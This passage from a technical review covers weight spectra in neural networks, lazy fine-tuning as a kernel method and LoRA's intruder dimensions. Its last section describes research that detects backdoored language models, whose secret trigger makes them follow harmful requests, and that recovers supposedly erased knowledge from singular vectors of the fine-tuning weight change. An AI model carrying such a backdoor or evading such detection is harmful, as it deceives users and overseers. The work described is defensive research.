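The upper edge still settles to a fixed value as the network widens, provided that N/d is much larger than

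$$\sqrt{C/d}+\frac{C/d}{\theta^2\left(1+\sqrt{C/d}\right)}.$$

For C = d and θ = 1 this is 1.5, so at N = 15d the edge is within about 10 percent of its final value. Behaviour may therefore stay stable across widths, which helps developers reuse learning rates under μP, even when the outlier picture fails.

The toy model covers one step of a linear network with unrelated outputs, whereas the words a language model predicts are strongly related. The experiments differ in training method as well as number of outputs. Lauditi and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 networks with SGD and the ImageNet and language models with Adam, adding weight decay for the language models. Kothapalli and colleagues got heavy tails from a few Adam steps on a single-output target, so the optimiser could account for some of the difference.

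### Many learned directions at once

If the learned directions are numerous but fewer than the dimensions of the matrix, the signal can form a second bulk. Forner and colleagues worked out when this bulk separates from the noise. They add a signal to a random matrix. The signal has r nonzero singular values, all of strength θ, where r is a fixed fraction ρ of the total number of singular values.

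For a square matrix whose noise bulk ends at 2, a single signal needs a strength above 1. With many equal signals, the threshold for two separate bulks is approximately

$$\theta_{\text{crit}}^2\approx 1+2.4\,\rho^{1/3}.$$

The cube root makes the threshold rise quickly. If 10 of 10,000 directions carry a signal, ρ is 0.001 and the required strength is about 1.11. With 100 directions, it is about 1.23. A signal of strength 1.15 would therefore be separate from the noise in the first case but not in the second. The threshold keeps rising as more directions carry a signal, then falls when nearly all of them do. The threshold changes less for matrices that are far from square.

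Noise also spreads equal signals apart. For strong signals, Forner and colleagues' formula puts the squared singular values of a square matrix in a band of

$$\theta^2+2\;\pm\;\theta\sqrt{8\rho}.$$

One hundred signals of equal strength 3 in a matrix of size 10,000 would have singular values from roughly 3.2 to 3.4. So a spread of large singular values does not by itself mean that the network learned some directions more strongly than others. But if the signal strengths follow a power law, the upper part of the noisy spectrum keeps that power law.

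Like the BBP formulas, these assume a signal that is independent of the noise.

### Fine-tuning as a kernel method

For a fine-tuned network, W0 is the pretrained weights and ΔW is the change from fine-tuning. The linear approximation applies around any starting point, so fine-tuning can be lazy even if pretraining was not. The fixed kernel is then the NTK of the pretrained network, which contains the features learned in pretraining.

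In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) wanted to explain why a model with 100 million or more parameters does not overfit when fine-tuned on a couple of dozen examples. A kernel description helps explain this because kernel regression has one coefficient for each training example. With two dozen examples, there are only two dozen coefficients to determine, however many parameters the network has.

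"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" (2022) extended the NTK to Adam and derived conditions under which it should describe fine-tuning. In experiments on 14 language tasks, fine-tuning often behaved like a kernel method when the task was presented as a missing word to fill in. To classify a film review, for example, the prompt can add "It was" and a blank after the review, and the model then chooses between "great" and "terrible".

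One possible reason is that training is lazier when the initial error is small, according to the criterion of Chizat and colleagues. A model that already predicts words may start closer to the right answer if the task asks for a word. The experiments used little data for fine-tuning, so the result may not hold for the much longer training that turns a language model into a chat assistant.

Later work has tried to make the kernel description more reliable. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) describes a method that penalises changes in the parameters to keep fine-tuning close to its linear approximation, then uses the eigenvalues of the resulting NTK to predict performance and choose which layers to train. The paper also reports its own check for lazy training on LLaMA-3-8B to support a kernel analysis of its results.

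Lazy fine-tuning leaves the spectrum of the full weight matrix almost unchanged, including every outlier from pretraining, so those outliers can't be used to tell whether the fine-tuning was lazy. That requires examining ΔW, the change in the weights during fine-tuning, as Thamm and colleagues recommended for lazy networks that start from random weights. ΔW is often easier to compute for language models, because many developers publish the pretrained model alongside the fine-tuned one.

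### New directions from low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper way to fine-tune. It freezes the pretrained matrix and learns only a low-rank change,

$$\Delta W = s\,BA,$$

where s is a constant, B has r columns and A has r rows. B starts at zero and A at random. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 16 trains about 131,000.

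LoRA often matches the accuracy of full fine-tuning, but Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two change the spectrum differently. They compared the ten leading singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix with all the singular vectors of the pretrained one, and called a vector an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to every pretrained vector fell below a threshold. Like an outlier that emerges from a random initial matrix, an intruder dimension is a strong direction that was not prominent in the starting matrix.

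The experiments covered RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on six text-classification tasks, and two LLaMA models on code, mathematics and instruction following. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing singular vectors and values, and almost never produced intruder dimensions, even with lenient thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. LoRA produced many in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16 and in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256. A LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics with LoRA at rank 2,048 had none and closely resembled the fully fine-tuned model.

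Intruder dimensions grew gradually during training. Their singular values rose and they climbed the ranking while still changing direction. Their number increased with the size of the fine-tuning dataset up to a point, then levelled off. The random initialization of A did not affect the pattern, which also appeared in four variants of LoRA.

To find out what intruder dimensions do, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the corresponding singular values after fine-tuning. The model's loss on text like its pretraining data improved a lot, while its performance on the new task dropped only slightly. Shrinking other singular values did not have this effect, so the intruder dimensions caused much of the model's forgetting but contributed little to the new skill. When they fine-tuned models on several tasks in a row, LoRA models accumulated intruder dimensions and tended to do worse on the earlier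 tasks.

At equal accuracy on the new task, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, though some combinations of learning rate and s reversed this. For a given setting, the models that generalised best had the fewest intruder dimensions. In these experiments, these prominent new directions in the spectrum mostly reflected how the update was restricted.

### Reading behaviours from the change in the weights

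In other cases, the leading directions of ΔW match specific things a model has learned. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use them to detect behaviours added during fine-tuning, without access to the fine-tuning data.

Their method subtracts the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones for each layer's attention-output and down-projection matrices, which write directly into the running vector. It then computes the singular value decomposition of each difference and keeps the 20 left singular vectors with the largest singular values, which gives 40 directions per layer.

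While the model processes ordinary text, the method records the range of cosine similarities between the activations and each direction. It flags any later input whose similarity falls outside one of these ranges, then widens that range to include it. The newest of n ordinary inputs has about a 2/n chance of setting a new minimum or maximum along a given direction. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, which falls as n grows.

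Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on backdoored models, which follow harmful requests when a prompt contains a secret trigger. The backdoors came from LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with poisoned data. In nine setups, the method detected 93 to 100 percent of the triggered responses the first time they occurred, with false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of ordinary inputs.

In one of these models, a direction in the weights revealed more than the activations did. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation in a set of activations, separated triggered prompts from the rest when the sample contained 313 triggered prompts, but failed when it contained only 10. A single singular vector of ΔW separated the two groups cleanly and did not confuse harmful requests with triggered ones. It ranked twelfth by singular value in the attention-output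 matrix of one layer, so looking only at the largest outlier would have missed it.

Results were less consistent for models trained to forget a topic. Across three such models, the method detected between 36 and 95 percent of the questions about the forgotten material. Zhong and Raghunathan also recovered some of the supposedly erased knowledge by changing activations along the directions the method had found, which shows that these directions influence the model's behaviour.

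The researchers then applied the method to three widely used chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The directions corresponded to mathematical problem solving, emoji, Chinese ideological content and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The researchers checked their findings for OLMo against its fine-tuning data, which its developers publish, and found matching material.

Staats and colleagues also saw the least structure in the attention-output and down-projection matrices when they examined block 10 of pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. As in lazy networks, a signal too weak to show up in the weights W can stand out in their change ΔW.

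Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the method on the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the pretrained ones. Detection was perfect for some models and little better than chance for others.
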